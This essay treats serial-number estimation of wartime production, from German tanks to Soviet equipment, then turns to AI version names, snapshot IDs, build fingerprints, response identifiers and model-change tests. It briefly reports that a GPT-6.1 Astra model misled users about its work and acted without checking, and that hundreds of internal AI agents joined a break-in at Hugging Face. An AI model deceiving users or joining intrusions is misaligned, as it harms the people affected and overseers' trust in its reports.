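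The markings also provided information that conventional intelligence almost entirely lacked. Before the first tank report, Allied intelligence did not know how many firms assembled German tanks or which were the most important. The report also showed that two manufacturers made all the tank engines. The 1944 truck report used a sample of just over 1 percent of 1942 production, but it ranked the firms correctly and listed the types they made where Ruggles and Brodie could check it against the firms' records.

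### Whether the comparison is fair

The serial-number results were much closer to the truth than the other estimates Ruggles and Brodie chose to print. Scientific American makes the broader claim that they were much closer than any other estimates. But Ruggles and Brodie do not list every estimate the EWD made or every conventional estimate of the same products, and they were judging a method they were recommending.

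Another problem is that the two sets of estimates were made at different times. All three conventional tank figures come from *Munitions Record No. 24* of 10 August 1942, months before the EWD began its work on tires. The analysts turned to tanks only after the tire work had produced results, so the serial-number estimates in the same table are at least several months newer. By then the analysts had had time to collect evidence from North Africa that nobody had in August 1942.

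They may also have kept improving their estimates. The first tank report put 1942 production at 3,400, or 283 a month, while the comparison with *Munitions Record* gives an estimate of 327 for August. *German Tank Monthly Acceptances* shows that August was an ordinary month, with 323 tanks accepted against a monthly average of 329 for the year, so the higher estimate looks like a later revision. The same compilation lists 3,951 tanks for 1942, excluding command tanks and the Czech type, so the first report's figure was at least 14 percent too low.

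Some of the evidence favors Ruggles and Brodie. The figures in *Munitions Record* were the combined view of the American and British intelligence agencies, not the estimates of one badly informed office. Lack of time was not the main difficulty either. By August 1942 the agencies had had two years to gather information about June 1940, yet their figure for that month was the least accurate of the three, at eight times the recorded output.

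The agencies also seem to have kept their figures for some time. At 1,550 tanks a month, output would be 18,600 a year, close to the 18,000 that Allied intelligence still accepted for 1942 when the first tank report appeared. Ruggles and Brodie do not date that report, but it covered production to the end of 1942, so Allied intelligence probably accepted the figure until at least 1943.

Ruggles and Brodie print no conventional estimates of total tank production for 1943 and 1944. Conventional intelligence may have improved a great deal once the Allies captured more prisoners and documents and the EWD's results were in circulation. The large gap in accuracy in the popular story is from 1940 to 1942, and their account does not show how wide it was by the Normandy landings.

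Ruggles and Brodie's account also leaves out decrypted German messages. The Allies were reading German radio traffic enciphered with the Enigma machine, and called the resulting intelligence Ultra. Ultra was still secret in 1947, so Ruggles and Brodie could not have written about it even if they knew of it. Lewis includes intercepted and decoded transmissions among the sources of the estimate of 1,400 tanks, but Ruggles and Brodie mention only secret sources, interrogations, prewar data and the order of battle.

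The blog post *Economic Intelligence* asks whether the serial-number work was partly a cover story for production figures that the Allies already had from Ultra. It points out that some of the EWD's analysts were on loan from the OSS and may have had clearance to see the decrypts. It also suggests a less dramatic possibility, that German radio messages did not mention some of these products.

The serial-number estimates for tanks are unlikely to have been a cover for Ultra, at least in the early years. If Ultra had given the Allies accurate production figures by August 1942, their agencies would probably not have agreed on 1,550 tanks a month, unless the people who compiled that estimate were not allowed to see the decrypts. The EWD's mistakes also look genuine. An office disguising good figures from Ultra would have had no reason to miss most of the assault guns or to invent thousands of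 V-1s.

This leaves open how much Ultra contributed later in the war. The historian Harold Deutsch, whom the blog post cites, gives only general categories for what Ultra supplied and emphasizes the order of battle. Better information about units would have improved one of the two conventional methods, because an analyst who knew from a division's messages how many tanks it had would not have to assume it had its full allotment. He would still have to estimate losses and reserves.

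### Whether the estimates changed any decisions

According to War History Online, the Allies prepared for D-Day assuming that Germany was making 246 tanks a month, and would have postponed the landings if they had believed the figure of 1,000 to 1,400. The site gives no source for this.

There are several reasons to doubt that a low estimate of German tank production persuaded the Allies to invade France. The agencies believed Germany was making 1,550 tanks a month in August 1942, and the Allies still landed in North Africa that November, although they expected to meet far fewer German tanks there than in France. The figure of 246 is probably an average that somebody calculated after the war. The estimate that Ruggles and Brodie connect with the Normandy landings was for the Panther, and it made the outlook worse. They say it forewarned the Allies, but they do not describe any change of plan.

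The tire study had a clearer use. Assuming the same mix of tires, making around a million a month would have taken more than five times as much rubber as the German tire industry needed, so anyone who used that figure to work out how long German rubber stocks would last would have been badly wrong. The study also gave target planners each plant's location and output. Ruggles and Brodie call this a firm basis for judging the tire industry as a target, but they don't say what the planners decided.

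Other studies had less influence because the Allies had little interest in the industries they covered. The planners never seriously considered the gun industry as a target, and the EWD stopped making general studies of trucks partly because the truck industry had limited strategic importance.

The best-documented effect of the markings on a decision is that planners rejected the ammunition industry as a bombing target. Ruggles and Brodie say the markings were instrumental in that choice, but the evidence was the age of captured shells, and the analysts did not need to know how many shells Germany was making.

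## Later uses, countermeasures, and the conditions the method needs

American forces in Korea collected markings much as the EWD's field teams had done in Europe. North Korean and Chinese troops used a lot of Soviet equipment, so the war of 1950–53 gave American analysts samples from an industry they could not visit.

### Markings on Soviet equipment in Korea

Two catalogue records at Japan's national library show how organized the collection was. The National Diet Library's *USSR 0400 Weapons part05* lists American reports from early 1951, including "Serial Numbers on Soviet Artillery" and one on the markings and serial numbers of Russian vehicles. "Marking Report No. 4" is dated 26 January 1951, seven months after the war began.

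The second record, Far East Command's *Technical Intelligence* (1952), describes a folder from the American headquarters in Tokyo. The folder's contents include a guide to collecting markings from Soviet chemical weapons, a file on camera kits for photographing markings, machine-tabulated data from small arms, and a paper about Korean civilians who were scrapping Russian armored vehicles. Scrapping the vehicles would have destroyed any numbers the teams had not yet recorded.

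The titles do not show what the analysts concluded, but Sinkov, an official of the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service, gives some idea in *Soviet Science and Technology*, a paper he wrote in 1954–55. He calls the equipment captured in Korea the most fruitful recent source of its kind on Soviet technology, and says studies of it sometimes revealed how many of an item the Soviets had made and where. He does not explain how, but the analysts probably used markings, since little else on a captured gun could show how many others existed.

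Sinkov also gives two limitations. The samples were small, and the equipment could be several years old. Old equipment is good evidence of what a factory made in the past but weak evidence of what it is making now.

According to a 2008 article by Arthur Volz, German intelligence analyzed factory markings on Soviet equipment during the Second World War, before the Americans did.

### Counting assembly lines instead

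The German work may have influenced later American estimates indirectly. The figures in the CIA's *The Tank and Assault Gun Industry of the USSR* (1953) start from wartime production rates in captured German intelligence files. The Germans had reached those rates by three methods, which are not named in the declassified text. One could have been the analysis of markings.

To estimate production after the war, the CIA analysts counted assembly lines. At its wartime peak, the plant at Nizhniy Tagil in the Urals had made 21 medium tanks a day on three identical lines. Each line held about 28 tanks, and a tank took 97 hours to get through assembly and final acceptance. A tank therefore left each line about every three and a half hours:

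97 / 28 = 3.46 hours per tank, and 24 / 3.46 = 6.9 tanks a day

By the end of 1945, the plant had converted two of the lines to making railroad cars. The analysts concluded that the third was still producing about seven tanks a day.

This assumes that the line ran around the clock at full capacity. The analysts had reports of three daily shifts in the late 1940s but no direct evidence of how fully the plants were used. They reasoned that a planned economy would not set aside more capacity than it needed. For 1950 and 1951 they had very little information about the tank lines. They knew that Nizhniy Tagil was making railroad cars at about the same rate as before, and inferred that the tank line had not changed either.

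The CIA report used such reasoning to estimate 10,950 tanks and assault guns for 1951, and a total Soviet stock of 59,388 at the start of 1952. The last few digits of the second figure are not meaningful. Ruggles and Brodie had criticized this kind of estimate six years earlier.

More reports did not solve the problem. The CIA analysts drew on some 60,000 documents, including many from returned prisoners of war. Together, the prisoners had reported nearly every heavy industrial plant as a tank factory, but many of these plants had only been scrapping or repairing wrecks left over from the war.

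### What the CIA was observing

A later table, the CIA's *Production of Soviet Land Combat Equipment(Sanitized) 1944-1962*, seems to use a different method. For each plant and year, it gives a number of "observations" and a figure for "indicated production". The observations could in principle be sightings of equipment, but the production figures suggest that they were markings. Two of the guns show why:

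| Weapon and plant | Period | Observations | Indicated production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 mm anti-tank gun, Plant No. 235 | Four successive years | 0, 13, 0, 9 | 1,014, 1,014, 610, 610 |
| 122 mm howitzer, Plant No. 9 | Two successive years | 0, 24 | 195, 194 |

In each case, a year without observations has the same production as the following year, or differs from it by one gun. Serial numbers would explain this. Suppose the analysts knew roughly what serial number the howitzers had reached before the year without observations, and had 24 howitzers from the following year. They could tell that the plant had made 389 howitzers in the two years, but not how many it had made in each. Dividing 389 as evenly as possible gives 195 and 194.

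Somebody counting guns on parade or measuring factory floors would have no reason to estimate a two-year total and then split it. A distant sighting would also rarely reveal which plant made a gun, or when. The observations were therefore probably markings that included a serial number, a date and some sign of the maker, although the pattern in the figures is indirect evidence.

The CIA table's figures for the T-54, the main Soviet medium tank of the 1950s, seem to come from a different calculation. All 11 annual figures for individual plants are multiples of 12, so the analysts probably estimated a monthly rate and multiplied it by 12.

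The highest annual figure for Nizhniy Tagil is 1,368 T-54s, or 114 a month. The 1953 report's rate of seven tanks a day would come to over 2,500 a year. If the later figures do come from markings, counting assembly lines gave an estimate almost twice as high. That gap is much smaller than the one for German tanks. Only Soviet factory records could show which figure for Nizhniy Tagil was closer.

### Why the 1965 panel would not give a number

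In the early 1960s, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara wanted to know how much equipment the Soviet army had. *A Study of the Soviet Ground Forces* (1965), by a joint panel of the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, concluded that the evidence was too thin to estimate Soviet stocks or production within useful limits. The panel wrote that any total calculated would be one of many "widely different and equally likely possibilities".

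The table of observations is probably an appendix to this study, because a list that follows it matches the panel's description of its Appendix B. If so, the panel had production figures and still considered them inadequate. It made an exception for a few items but did not name them in the declassified text.

The panel also tried the wartime method of multiplying the number of units by their standard equipment. Its own figures for Soviet troops in East Germany, the ones Western observers could see best, show how unreliable this was:

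| Vehicle | Number the units should have had, 1962 | Number the panel thought they had |
|---|---|---|
| PT-76 light tank | 480 | 340 |
| BTR-40 armored carrier | 1,070 | 560 |
| BTR-152 armored carrier | 2,380 | 3,240 |
| BTR-50P armored carrier | 3,020 | 200 |

An analyst who relied on the standard tables would have credited these troops with fifteen times as many BTR-50Ps as the panel thought they had. The panel believed its own figures, in the second column, could be wrong by 10 to 40 percent.

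Even an exact count in East Germany would not have given the number produced. New models reached the troops there gradually, and the Soviet Union exported some of them before those units had a full set. In 1962, about 900 T-34 tanks were still in service in East Germany, although the Soviets had stopped making them in the 1940s. The CIA/DIA Panel found no stable relationship between deliveries to East Germany and production.

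The study's declassified text does not discuss serial numbers. But the CIA removed about two pages from the start of the section on establishing minimum production, and a serial number is an obvious way to establish a minimum. The missing pages may instead cover something else, such as intercepted messages.

Whatever those pages contain, the analysts, unlike the EWD, had no regular supply of captured equipment. The CIA/DIA Panel writes that information had been plentiful for 1946–53 and scarce since. Western observers first saw the T-62 tank in East Germany in 1963, two years after it became available to the Soviet army, and did not see one in the Soviet Union until late 1964. With so little access to the tank, analysts were unlikely to have a good sample of its serial numbers.

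### A visit to a factory and a home computer

Outsiders can sometimes read serial numbers without capturing any equipment. In a 1994 article, Roger Johnson describes how Israel let some Americans see the production line of its Merkava tank in the 1980s. Israel kept the number of tanks secret, but the tanks on the line had serial numbers. Because a tank on the line is the newest one, its number is close to the total built so far, provided the series starts at 1 and has no gaps. A visitor who came back a year later could subtract the first number from the second to get a year's output, even without knowing where the series began.

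Commercial products are even easier to count this way, because anyone can buy them. The computing blog Pagetable used serial numbers to estimate that about 12.5 million Commodore 64 home computers had been built, in line with the lowest of the other estimates. This agreement gives some support to the lower figures, though it is weaker evidence than a check against factory records. The surviving machines are not a perfectly random sample, but there is no obvious reason why high-numbered computers would survive much more often than low-numbered ones.

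### What it costs to hide a count

A manufacturer that wants to keep its output secret can disguise its serial numbers in several ways. All of them make the numbers less useful to the manufacturer too, though some only slightly.

The German letter codes that replaced makers' names did not hide how many weapons there were, and they confused some of the factories that used them. Such a code can hide the maker only if new nameplates and inspectors' stamps are introduced at the same time.

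Starting at a false number is the easiest countermeasure, since the factory can begin at 5,001 and carry on as usual. It is very effective against an enemy with one captured tank. If the tank is number 5,030 and the enemy assumes the series starts at 1, the formula gives an estimate of 10,059 tanks instead of a few dozen.

A false starting number gives almost no protection once the enemy has serial numbers from 20 tanks. The enemy can use the formula for an unknown first number, which raises the standard deviation of the estimate only from about 5 to about 7 percent. A false starting number also doesn't hide the rate of production, because the enemy can compare the highest numbers from two months.

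If a factory skips half of its serial numbers, an enemy who does not know this will estimate twice the real output. The factory has to skip them irregularly. If it used only even numbers, ten captured tanks would probably reveal the pattern, since ten tanks from a complete series would all have even numbers only about once in a thousand samples.

Irregular gaps are much harder to detect, but they hide total output better than changes in output. As long as the factory always skips the same share of numbers, its output will still appear to double when it doubles. One reliable production figure from another source would also reveal the share and let the enemy correct every earlier estimate.

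A maker that skips serial numbers has to keep a list of the ones it has used. Otherwise, a clerk who finds no record of tank 4,817 cannot tell whether the tank is missing or was never built. Skipping numbers also makes the maker look stronger than it is, which may deter an enemy or persuade it to build more tanks.

In Ken Follett's novel *Code to Zero*, the numbers on American Jupiter-C rockets are in code, with the letters of "Huntsville" replacing the digits. H stands for 1, U for 2, N for 3 and T for 4, so rocket 13 is HN and rocket 24 is UT. Staff can read the numbers without a code book.

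An outsider with enough rockets in order of production can work out which digit each letter stands for, because the last letter cycles through the same ten letters while the first changes only once every ten rockets. This is easier than decoding the month letters on tires, which the EWD did. A stronger cipher would prevent it, but every repair depot would need the key, and an enemy who captured one copy could read all the numbers.

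**Using random numbers** does the most damage to an outsider's estimate, but it also makes the most work for the maker. Suppose a week's production of 250 gearboxes turns out to be defective. If the gearboxes are numbered consecutively, a mechanic only has to check whether a number falls between two values, but if the numbers are random, he needs a list of all 250. Parts books would need similar lists in place of their ranges of chassis numbers.

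The maker also has to avoid giving two units the same number. If it draws six-digit numbers at random for 1,000 tanks, the chance of at least one duplicate is about 40 percent. With eight digits, it is about half a percent. Shorter numbers are safe only if the maker checks each new one against those already in use.

Either way, the maker needs a lookup table that gives the model and date of manufacture for each number. Repair depots near the front need copies, and the enemy would probably capture one eventually, as the Allies captured German log books. The enemy would then have a complete list of the tanks instead of a sample.

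Suppliers would have to use random numbers too, or the enemy could use the serial numbers on gearboxes and wheels instead, as the EWD did. For the V-1, about 50 firms would have had to change their numbering.

**Keeping the equipment out of sight.** The CIA/DIA Panel mentions that the Soviets did not issue new equipment to troops near the border in East Germany. Serial numbers can then stay sequential because no outsider sees them, but the troops closest to the enemy have the oldest weapons. Soviet units also kept most of their vehicles in storage to make them last longer, and used them only in large exercises. Any secrecy this provided was probably a side effect. The panel suspected that storage had drawbacks, because vehicles deteriorate and crews get less experience with them.

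### Five conditions

The German and Soviet cases suggest that counting from serial numbers depends on five conditions.

1. The maker needs the mark for its own work. German tank assemblers went on numbering their tanks even after the army had ordered them to hide their names. Published statistics do not have this protection. Sinkov writes that Soviet officials seldom gave absolute figures, preferring percentages, and sometimes published planned output in place of actual output. They could do this without disrupting a single factory.

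2. Every unit carries a mark from a series that the outsider knows about. The V-2s that Germany fired at England and Belgium met this condition, but the EWD's first estimate missed the separate series for test rockets.

3. The numbers follow the order of production. Continental's tires met this condition. The chassis numbers of German tanks met it only within each band, and the EWD had to allow for the gaps.

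4. Outsiders can get a sample, and a unit's number does not affect its chance of being in it. The EWD corrected for the surplus of aircraft tires in its collection, but not for the assault guns that its field teams had neglected. For Soviet equipment after the Korean War, the sample was often too small or too old to show current production, even if the factories were numbering everything in perfect order.

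5. The numbered unit is the thing worth counting. A Merkava's serial number belongs to a finished tank, but the EWD's numbers for the V-1 belonged to parts, many of which never went into a bomb. This kind of failure is easy to miss because serial numbers alone give no warning of it.

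## Version names, build codes and request numbers of AI systems

German tank assemblers numbered their tanks so that mechanics could order the right parts. AI companies label their models for a similar reason, since a business that builds software on one version needs to know when the company replaces it. Customers see a public version name such as GPT-6.2 Astra and often a more exact identifier for the snapshot behind it. Some services also return a code for the servers and settings that produced a response, and many put a separate number on each response.

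### Version names

The developer chooses the public names and can change the naming scheme at any time. Google began a new scheme with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026, according to The News International's *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Google's earlier names, such as Gemini 3.5 Pro and 3.8 Flash, combined a number with a word for the product line.

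Google later added Gemini 4 Carbon, which Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) lists among the rivals of OpenAI's newest models. Argon is element 18 and carbon is element 6, so the models were not released in order of atomic number. Two names are too few to show whether the order is alphabetical, but if it is, there may be a model beginning with B that outsiders have not seen.

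One version number can cover several models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), a safety report, describes GPT-5.2 as a family and lists two members, Instant and Thinking. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives the same number to two models, one of which costs four times as much to use as the other. Anthropic also used the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet for two successive models, which it released four months apart in 2024.

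A customer may get an answer from a different model than the one requested. Mynavi News reports that when OpenAI compared its new model with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, it left out nine tasks in which a substitute model had replaced Fable.

A name does not correspond to one training run either. Developers usually train a base model on a large body of text, then train it further in separate runs. Some of these use reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had held back some of its larger reinforcement learning runs for "future versions of Astra", and that it restarted a large one on 28 August. These runs may have gone into GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or a model not known outside the company.

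Several named models can also come from one training run. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*, OpenAI hopes to build later GPT-6 models on the base model of the canceled GPT-6.1 Astra. If it does, Astra will be missing from the list of released models even though much of its training went into products that people can buy.

### What a missing version can mean

Gemini 3.5 Pro was one of two expected models that did not appear in 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised it for June, but Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* gives no new date because Google no longer plans to release it. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* concludes that Google chose to work on Gemini 4 instead. Neither outlet reports whether Google had finished training 3.5 Pro, so the name could refer to a finished model,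 an abandoned training run or only a plan. Google had released Argon to developers and businesses worldwide by mid-October, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra but canceled its release in late September, after staff found in testing that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done or carried on with a task without checking with them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the launch of the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The released Astra models therefore go from 6 to 6.2.

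Someone who lists all the GPT-6 models together will not notice that Astra has no version 6.1, because OpenAI released a GPT-6.1 Sol. Analysts would make a similar mistake if they pooled tanks from two factories that used the same serial numbers. Listing Astra and Sol separately reveals the gap but does not explain it. OpenAI numbered both of its November models 6.2, and to give them matching numbers it would have had to skip 6.1 for Astra even if it had never trained a 6.1 Astra model.

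The gap also appeared only on 17 November. Until then, GPT-6 was the newest Astra, and a canceled model at the end of a series leaves no gap in the numbering. Outsiders knew about GPT-6.1 Astra in September because OpenAI had talked about it, and about Gemini 3.5 Pro because Pichai had promised it. Even now, the missing 6.1 doesn't show how many candidates OpenAI tried for that release.

Version numbers are also a poor measure of the pace of research. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI paused training for its most capable systems and had only recently resumed it when GPT-6.2 came out. Astra's version number rose by two steps in the eleven weeks that included this pause. It could have risen by one or by ten, since no rule connects the size of the step to the amount of work.

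### Dated snapshots

Developers who use a model through a programming interface, or API, can often request an exact snapshot. OpenAI's identifiers from 2023 and early 2024 included gpt-4-0613, gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-4-0125-preview. The four digits give a month and a day but no year. Sorted by number, the January snapshot comes first, although OpenAI released it last, in January 2024. An analyst has to find the year from other evidence, as the EWD did with the year letters on tires. OpenAI later added the year, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06.

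Tires were marked with their date of manufacture, but the date on a snapshot seems to be closer to its release. OpenAI's guide *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*, published on 6 November 2023, already listed gpt-4-1106-preview as available. Training must have ended earlier, but the identifier does not show how much earlier.

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the model finished training in August 2022 and was released to the public in March 2023. This seven-month delay is the equivalent of pipeline time. An outsider who used release dates to judge what OpenAI could do internally would have been at least seven months behind. The same correction can't be reliably applied to other models, because a developer can shorten testing or hold a model back.

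Dated identifiers let an outsider list the public snapshots but don't show how many others the developer saved between two dates. Sequential numbers would be more informative. In 2024 Google offered gemini-1.5-pro-001 and gemini-1.5-pro-002. If the next had been 005, the gap might have suggested that 003 and 004 existed but were not released. What it meant would still depend on whether Google numbered every candidate or only those it meant to release.

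Many services also accept an undated name, such as gpt-3.5-turbo, which the company can redirect to a newer snapshot. The customer's software then gets a different model under the same name, and the customer needs some other mark in the response to notice the change.

### Codes for the serving configuration

In November 2023 OpenAI added a build identifier, a field called system_fingerprint. Language models normally give varying answers to the same question, but OpenAI had begun to let developers set a "seed", a number that makes the answers mostly repeatable. The new field was meant to warn developers when a change on OpenAI's side might change the answers even with the same seed. OpenAI does not derive the identifier from the text of the answer.

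*如何通过新的 seed 参数使您的 completions 输出可复现*, a Chinese translation of the guide, defines the code more fully as an identifier for a combination of the model's parameters, the infrastructure and other settings on OpenAI's servers. The code changes when OpenAI updates the infrastructure's numerical configuration, which was expected to happen a few times a year according to the guide, or when the customer changes the request's settings. Tracking OpenAI's changes therefore requires sending exactly the same request each time.

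If the code differs between two requests, a change was made at some point between them. The code does not show whether OpenAI replaced the model or only adjusted its servers.

In practice the codes were harder to follow than the definition suggests. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes sending four requests to each of several models. Two of the names gave these results:

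| Name requested | Responses with fp_b28b39ffa8 | Responses with fp_c2295e73ad |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 3 | 1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 3 | 1 |

The user concluded that the codes were fairly useless for tracking updates, since one model could have several at once, but they can still help identify which model a name refers to. The dated and undated names returned the same two codes, and each code covers the model's parameters, so the undated name almost certainly pointed to the January snapshot. The EWD used inspectors' stamps in much the same way to connect coded tanks with named ones.

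The codes in the table look random, so the highest one does not indicate how many configurations are in use, but repeat sightings still allow an estimate. Both codes appeared more than once in the eight responses. By the rule that Turing and Good used, the estimated chance that the next response would show a new code is therefore zero, and the estimated number of configurations in use is two.

If a third configuration had been handling a tenth of the requests, the chance of missing it in eight responses would have been 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. A bigger sample would reduce that risk, but it would still give only the number of configurations, and each could run on ten servers or ten thousand.

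OpenAI provided the field for its customers' convenience and could stop providing it without disrupting its own work. Only two models supported it at first, and coverage remained patchy. In February 2024 a user reported in *No system fingerprints for GPT-4-0613* that the field was empty for that snapshot but not for two newer ones. In another thread, *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, a participant found it disabled or broken for all but one model.

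OpenAI has since marked its guide as archived. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its own cloud, tells developers in its reference pages to use the field to monitor changes. Those pages cover o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, so the field was at least still documented after the problems of 2024.

The software developer Vincent Schmalbach points out that the field is not an industry standard, and that other companies may omit it or define it differently. In 2025, Google's Gemini API returned a field called modelVersion, which identified the model that produced each response, and Anthropic's API also returned a model identifier. Neither returned a separate code for the serving configuration, so a customer who suspected an unannounced change had to look for signs of it in the responses.

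### Names of unreleased models

Some names become public before the models do. Companies test unreleased models on comparison sites, where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Programmers also search the code of apps and websites for unannounced names. A name in an app's code is weak evidence that a model exists, because a programmer can add a menu entry for a product that is only planned.

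In spring 2024, an unfamiliar model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing AI models. It was followed by im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot and im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot. Many users guessed from the quality of the answers that OpenAI had made them. On 13 May, when OpenAI announced GPT-4o, its researcher William Fedus confirmed that the company had been testing a version of it under the third name. That name was therefore evidence of a real model shortly before its release, but someone counting the names could easily have concluded that OpenAI had three new products.

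Comparison sites can also show how many candidates a company is trying. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Meta made two Llama 4 models available for download in April 2025. The researchers attributed private models to companies mainly by asking the models who had trained them.

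This is one of the few cases in which outsiders have counted a company's unreleased models. The count of 27 is a minimum, because Meta could have tested others internally or on days when nobody was collecting data. The 27 are also variants, which can share a base model and differ only in the last and cheapest stage of training. Outsiders could count them because Meta wanted votes from the public. A company using a model only for its own research has no reason to put it on such a site.

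Companies' statements sometimes hint at unreleased models. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally released model to reach the "High" level in tests of how far AI can speed up AI research. The phrase "externally released" could mean that an unreleased model, perhaps GPT-6.1 Astra, reached that level earlier, or it could be ordinary legal caution.

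### Request, account and file numbers

Version names and snapshots identify designs. Services also number individual items, such as accounts, uploaded files and responses. How they assign these numbers determines what an outsider can learn from them.

Consecutive numbers reveal volume. Suppose someone opens an account with an AI service and gets number 4,100,000, then opens another a week later and gets number 4,380,000. If the service uses every number, it created 280,000 accounts that week. Like visitors to the Merkava production line, anyone who signs up can get the newest number, so they don't need a random sample or the tank formula.

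A consecutive number on every response would reveal even more. If customers and the company's own researchers shared one counter, an outsider could send just two requests, a day apart, and work out how many requests everybody had made in between, including those from agent instances working on unreleased models.

Random numbers contain no information about the total. The method of repeat sightings could in principle help estimate the number of accounts or files, since the same one can turn up twice, but it doesn't work for responses because a service uses each response number only once.

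**Time-ordered numbers** begin with the time of creation and usually continue with random characters. They show the order in which items were created but not how many there are. Two responses created a minute apart have time stamps that differ by a minute, whether the service handled ten requests in between or ten million.

OpenAI's response numbers seem to be of this kind. The user who reported the empty field for gpt-4-0613 posted a complete response, with an identifier that starts "chatcmpl-8v4ZV" and a creation time of 1,708,612,961 seconds after the start of 1970, which was 22 February 2024. The five characters after the hyphen can be read as a number in base 62, with the digits 0 to 9 followed by the capital letters and then the small ones. In that system, v is 57, Z is 35 and V is 31, so:

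8 × 62⁴ + 57 × 62³ + 4 × 62² + 35 × 62 + 31 = 131,812,961

This is exactly 1,576,800,000 less than the creation time, and 1,576,800,000 is the number of seconds in 50 years of 365 days. Somebody at OpenAI apparently wanted a clock that started around 2020 and didn't count the leap days.

OpenAI's documentation for the March 2023 launch of its chat API includes a second response that can be used to test this. Its ID starts with "chatcmpl-6p9XY". The same calculation gives 100,849,420, and adding 1,576,800,000 gives 1,677,649,420, the creation time printed in the example. If the five characters were random, the chance of an exact match would be about one in 900 million.

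Anyone who finds such an identifier in a screenshot or leaked log can therefore date the response to the second, provided OpenAI has kept the format. The other 24 characters look random, but two examples are too few to rule out a counter or server number among them.

RFC 9562, the 2024 internet standard for universally unique identifiers (UUIDs), offers both random and time-ordered layouts. A UUID has 128 bits, and version 4 fills 122 of them at random. Version 7 starts with 48 bits for the time in milliseconds. Another 74 bits are random, though a programmer may use some of them for a counter that keeps identifiers from the same millisecond in order. The older version 1 can include the network address of the computer that made the identifier. With enough version 1 identifiers that include this address, an outsider could count the computers issuing them, which may be far fewer than the computers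 running the models.

The standard's designers wanted many computers to create identifiers at the same time without getting each number from a central authority. That suits a service with thousands of servers, where a single counter would require coordination and could hold up every request if it failed.

The incentives are therefore almost the reverse of those in a tank factory. Random chassis numbers would have forced the Germans to keep lookup tables in every repair depot. A computer looks up a random identifier about as easily as a consecutive one, so an AI company can hide its volume with almost no extra work, and may do so without thinking about secrecy.

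### What outsiders can date and count

Of the five conditions that serial-number counting depends on, most of these marks fail at least the one that the numbered unit must be worth counting. They are more useful for dating changes:

| Mark | What it can date | What it can count |
|---|---|---|
| Version name | A product's release | Released products |
| Dated snapshot | A snapshot's release, roughly | Public snapshots |
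| system_fingerprint | A change in the model, servers or settings | Configurations in use |
| Name on a comparison site | The start of public testing | Variants tested there, as a minimum |
| Consecutive number | Its own issue, by comparison with dated neighbors | Everything issued between two numbers |
| Time-ordered identifier | The moment of creation | Nothing, unless it includes a counter |
| Random identifier | Nothing | Nothing without repeat sightings |

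Only the consecutive numbers are comparable to tank serial numbers, and even they would count accounts, files or requests rather than agent instances. Converting requests into agent instances also requires knowing how many requests each agent or person made. A total of 280,000 requests could come from 280 agents that each made 1,000, or from 280,000 people who each asked one question.

None of the public marks identifies a running copy. Copies of a snapshot are identical and need no separate spare parts, so a developer who starts another thousand has no reason to give the snapshot a new name. According to Digital Trends, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Nobody could have estimated that number from a list of OpenAI's models.

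Developers need to tell agent instances apart to trace an error or stop an instance that is misbehaving. Their logs probably contain a number or other identifier for each instance, but outsiders do not normally see these logs.

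## What an AI system's outputs reveal about its model and its workload

A model's outputs are the closest thing in AI to captured equipment, and anyone with an account can collect thousands of them. An output can contain traces of the model that wrote it even if the service returns no version field or build code. Researchers have made far more progress on identifying which model produced an output than on estimating how much work the models are doing.

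### Testing whether a service has changed models

A model fingerprint is a pattern in a model's outputs that lets outsiders recognize the model or notice that it has changed. One answer is rarely enough to do either, because a language model normally chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random and so gives different answers to the same prompt. An auditor therefore has to compare two collections of answers.

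Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to two sources, such as a service today and the same service last month. The test then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token:

difference = matches within A + matches within B − 2 × matches between A and B

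Each term is an average over pairs of answers. Suppose two answers from the same source match in 10 places on average. If answers from different sources also match in 10, the difference is zero. If they match in only 7, the difference is 10 + 10 − (2 × 7) = 6. To check whether chance could explain this difference, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random groups, recalculate the difference, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a difference of 6 or more, the auditor reports a change. When nothing has changed, this test gives a false alarm about 5 percent of the time.

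In their main trial, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a short passage from Wikipedia. They collected an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source, or 250 in all, each up to 50 tokens long. At the 5 percent false-alarm level, the test's median detection rate for compressed or watermarked versions of a model was 77.4 percent. It almost always detected when a completely different model had written the answers, but for some pairs of Meta's Llama models the rate was only about 75 percent.

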